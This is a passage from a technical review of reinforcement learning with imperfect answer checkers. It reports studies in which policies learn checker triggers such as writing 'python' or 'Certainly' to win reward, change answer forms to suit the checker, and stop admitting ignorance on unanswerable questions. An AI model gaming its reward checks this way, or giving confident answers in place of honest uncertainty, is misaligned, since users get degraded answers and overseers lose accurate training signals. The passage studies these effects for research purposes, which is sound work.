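| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
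| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases associated with correct answers spread through the outputs and cause a plateau, even if they are rare at first. Phrases associated with wrong answers cause a collapse if they are common at the start. If they start out rare, correct outputs without them earn most of the reward, and the phrases disappear.

Error rates measured before training therefore predict little about the trained policy. A checker that accepts every output containing "python" has a Youden's index J near 1 while the policy seldom writes the word, and a J of 0 once every output contains it. The theory for random errors assumes that J stays fixed. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, halving the accepted range, the initial error rate fell but the policy ended up worse.

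The plateaus and collapses recurred with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But a policy has to find the trigger first, and an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" trained normally. The policy also didn't exploit the checker when it accepted "python" outputs only half the time.

Natural errors can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, weak unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but policies trained with many more tests were only 0.2 points better on new problems, with an upper bound of 0.75. In the largest category of false acceptances, all 55 wrong programs were different, so there was no common trigger to learn. These models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger policy might find more errors to exploit.

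### Adding a perfect checker now and then

Egashira and colleagues also alternated the damaged checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker on one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. They had to use the perfect checker on every second step to prevent a collapse.

In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The damaged checker then accepted everything, so its steps had zero advantage and the policy learned only from the perfect checker's steps. A reward model that gave outputs slightly different scores would keep changing the policy, because group normalization enlarges even tiny differences.

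### What the policy gives up by adapting

The optimistic reading of these results is that a policy learns to write answers in forms its checker can confirm and stays accurate. Gupta and Joshi mention real policies that learned to put their final answers in a box because Math-Verify looks for one. In the running example, if the policy wrote every answer in standard form and was still correct half the time, the checker's recall would rise from 0.62 to 0.90 without changing the checker.

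The answers stay accurate in this scenario, but their form changes. A user who asks in English and gets an answer in Chinese is worse off in a way that the oracle reward doesn't measure. Adaptation can also have side effects that are hard to predict. When Egashira and colleagues combined the English rule with the "Certainly" trigger, Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

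Arithmetic is also unusually favorable, because the answer to a sum can be written in any language and with or without a displayed formula. Other questions may have correct answers only in a form the checker handles badly. If the checker confirms each output with probability g, a group of G outputs contains no confirmed output with probability (1 − g)^G. In the running example, g is 0.45 for standard answers and 0.10 for unusual ones. With groups of eight, the chance that a group has no confirmed output, and so gives no signal, is less than 1% for a question that takes standard answers and 43% for one that takes only unusual answers. If the checker never confirms answers in the required form, the policy learns nothing from the question.

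Egashira and colleagues similarly argue that if a checker rejects every answer in a domain, training there can only plateau. Gupta and Joshi list this among the experimental findings, but no training run tested it.

### Correct answers that have no confirmable form

The best evidence on answers that can't easily change form comes from Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two question sets, DeepScaleR and their own Principia Collection, with three checkers. DeepScaleR's answers are mostly numbers, while Principia's are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions. The table gives average accuracy over several benchmarks; before training, it was 13.3%.

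| Checker | Mostly numerical answers | Complex objects |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rule-based) | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| General-Verifier (fine-tuned, 1.5 billion parameters) | 29.9% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (prompted) | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The rule-based checker lowered scores by less than two points when answers were numerical, but removed most of the benefit of training when they were complex objects. Training on complex objects with Math-Verify also lowered accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.5% to 5.5%, even though its answers are whole numbers. Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the checker instead raised accuracy to 22.7%.

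Hidden positives may not be the whole cause. Aggarwal and colleagues had people label 168 cases in which Math-Verify disagreed with the language model o3. The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify wrongly rejected 70 of these answers and wrongly accepted 88. They sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so the counts don't show which error is more common in training. But the General-Verifier had 93% recall on the same cases and produced the worst policy, which again suggests that false acceptances can be more dangerous than false rejections.

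"I don't know" is another answer that a checker seldom confirms. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on math questions that all had reference answers, so admitting ignorance never earned a reward. When asked questions that have no answer, such as problems with a missing condition, the trained models declined at most 16% of the time, and usually about 1%. Refusals also fell on factual questions, although the models had been trained only on math.

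Replacing 10% of the training questions with unanswerable ones, where "I don't know" earned the reward, restored refusal rates to 70–99% for the three larger models. The smallest model improved much less. Accuracy on answerable questions mostly fell by a few points, and by up to 10 on one small competition set. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a model from a separate training pipeline also became worse at declining unanswerable questions after the stage that used checkable rewards.

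These refusals show that a policy can stop giving a kind of answer that never earns a reward, and keep avoiding it on questions where it would be right. They were not hidden positives, though, because every question in the standard training set had an answer.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a task in which only one of two verdicts can be confirmed. A model has to say whether a Python function is correct. It can prove the answer "buggy" by giving an input on which the function fails. No test can prove the answer "correct", so that answer gets a fixed reward without being checked.

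This reward can be too large or too small. When "correct" earned slightly more than the average attempt to find a bug, two code models recognized at most 3% of buggy functions by the end of training. When attempts earned three times as much, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct after 100 steps, down from 80% and 74%. In another run, one of them trained only on buggy functions, and by step 30 it didn't call any correct functions correct. Each setting had one run per model.

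They explain the spillover with gradients. To first order, an update on question i changes the log-odds of a verdict on question j by an amount proportional to

⟨∇xᵢ, ∇xⱼ⟩,

the inner product of the gradients of the two log-odds. On a logic task, this product was about as large between questions with opposite right answers as between questions with the same one. Early in training, an update therefore shifted the verdict on all questions almost equally. The same mechanism could carry a preference for confirmable answers to questions that the checker never sees.

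### From the checker's verdicts to a reward model

The policies discussed so far learned directly from verdicts. A reward model trained on those verdicts has the same bias, but passes it on to the policy in a more harmful way.

Suppose a group of eight contains seven wrong answers in standard form and one correct answer in an unusual form. The running example's checker confirms the correct answer 20% of the time, which gives it an advantage of +2.65. The other 80% of the time, all eight rewards are 0 and the policy doesn't change. The checker's verdicts therefore never push the policy in the wrong direction here. If a reward model learned from the same checker and scores only form, it gives the correct answer 0.10 and each wrong one 0.45, so the correct answer gets an advantage of −2.65 every time.

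The reward model in effect turns false rejections of one form into false acceptances of the other, and systematic false acceptances were the errors that caused plateaus and collapses. The harm depends on whether the reward model can also tell right from wrong among answers in the standard form. If it can, a policy that writes only standard answers still gets useful rewards, because the bonus for form is the same for every output and cancels out. If it can't, all the scores become equal once the policy has switched forms, and learning stops.

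Verdicts also can't correct a reward model on questions without reference answers, which is where reward models are useful. Nor can they teach it to tell right from wrong among kinds of output the checker never confirmed. The model has to score these by features it learned elsewhere, such as layout or vocabulary, and a policy can find wrong outputs that have those features. Cooper's fixed reward model collapsed even on questions with reference answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of reward models that score individual reasoning steps. A policy trained against one lost 43% of its gain in reward when its outputs were rephrased, meaning that much of what it had learned was a style of writing.

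Several studies transfer rewards or skills from checkable tasks to other tasks. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the training questions and the type of reward separately. The table shows part of their results for Qwen3-4B-Base. The last two columns are win rates on open-ended requests, judged by a language model.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
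|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math questions, rule-based checker | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math questions, reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Learning from a checker improved the open-ended answers considerably, but much less than training on chat requests did. Replacing the checker with a reward model on the math questions made little difference, so a preference for answer forms a checker can confirm probably doesn't explain most of the remaining gap. When Yin and colleagues followed the chat training with math training using the checker, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, but the Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Their reward model learned from human preferences, so the study can't show what a reward model inherits from a checker.

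Aggarwal and colleagues come closer to answering that question. They trained a language model judge with checkable rewards, then used its comparisons of outputs to train policies, including on instruction-following tasks that no checker covers. These policies outperformed those trained with rule-based verdicts or ordinary reward models. The judge worked better when trained on outputs from the policy it would score. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter reward model for free-form answers in fields such as medicine and economics, trained without extensive annotation in each field. The model relies on expert-written references, which should leave less room for a bias toward particular forms.

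These results are encouraging for reward models that learn from checkable tasks, but the average score can rise even if the judge consistently underrates one kind of correct answer. Faulty rewards may also hurt performance outside the training task. Gupta and Joshi report that a Llama model's accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9% when it trained on uncorrected rewards from a faulty checker. We can't tell from these figures whether a preference for certain forms caused the fall.

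None of these experiments isolates the transferred bias. Researchers could isolate it by training two reward models on the same outputs, one with true labels and one with a selective checker's verdicts. They would then compare the models' scores for correct answers of each form on questions the checker doesn't cover, and train a policy with each model. ImplicitRM trained policies with competing reward models, but every good response in its simulation had the same propensity.

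### Propensities go out of date during training

In the earlier example of decimals and fractions, an average propensity became outdated because the policy changed its mix of outputs. A policy that adapts to its checker shifts this mix toward the outputs the checker confirms.

A simple model shows how fast this can happen. Suppose that after each round the policy's correct outputs have the same mix of forms as the ones the checker confirmed in the previous round. The share of each form is then multiplied by e(x)/c, and the new average propensity is

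c′ = E[e(x)²]/c = c + Var(e(x))/c,

where the average and the variance are over the correct outputs of the previous round. Under SCAR the variance is zero and c never changes. In the running example, the average goes from 0.62 to 0.81 after one round and to 0.88 after two. So the estimate goes out of date fastest when propensities differ most, which is also when the developer most needs them.

The English rule was an extreme case because the checker went from rejecting almost all correct answers to rejecting very few, even though the rule stayed the same.

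Separate propensities for each form are more reliable, staying at 0.90 and 0.20 in this model as long as the mix within each form is stable. But there is soon little evidence for re-estimating them, because unusual answers fall from 40% of the correct outputs at the start to 13% after one round and 3% after two. Only 16 of 500 correct outputs would then be unusual, and the checker would confirm about three of them.

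Propensities can also change because the policy gets better at producing outputs that the checker confirms. In the logic task of Bottman and Oblomkov, a model outputs a verdict on whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, and the checker confirms the verdict "underivable" only if the model also lists everything that does follow. For one model, the share of correct "underivable" verdicts that came with a valid list rose from 77% before training to about 87% after training with the checker. The lists did not improve in a control condition that gave random rewards with the same average.

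In one set of these runs, the share of valid lists rose by 12 points. About 11 of those points came from better lists, and about 1 came from the policy no longer attempting questions where its lists had failed. A developer who kept using the old propensity would weight each confirmed verdict by 1.30 instead of 1.15, and so overestimate the number of correct verdicts by 13%.
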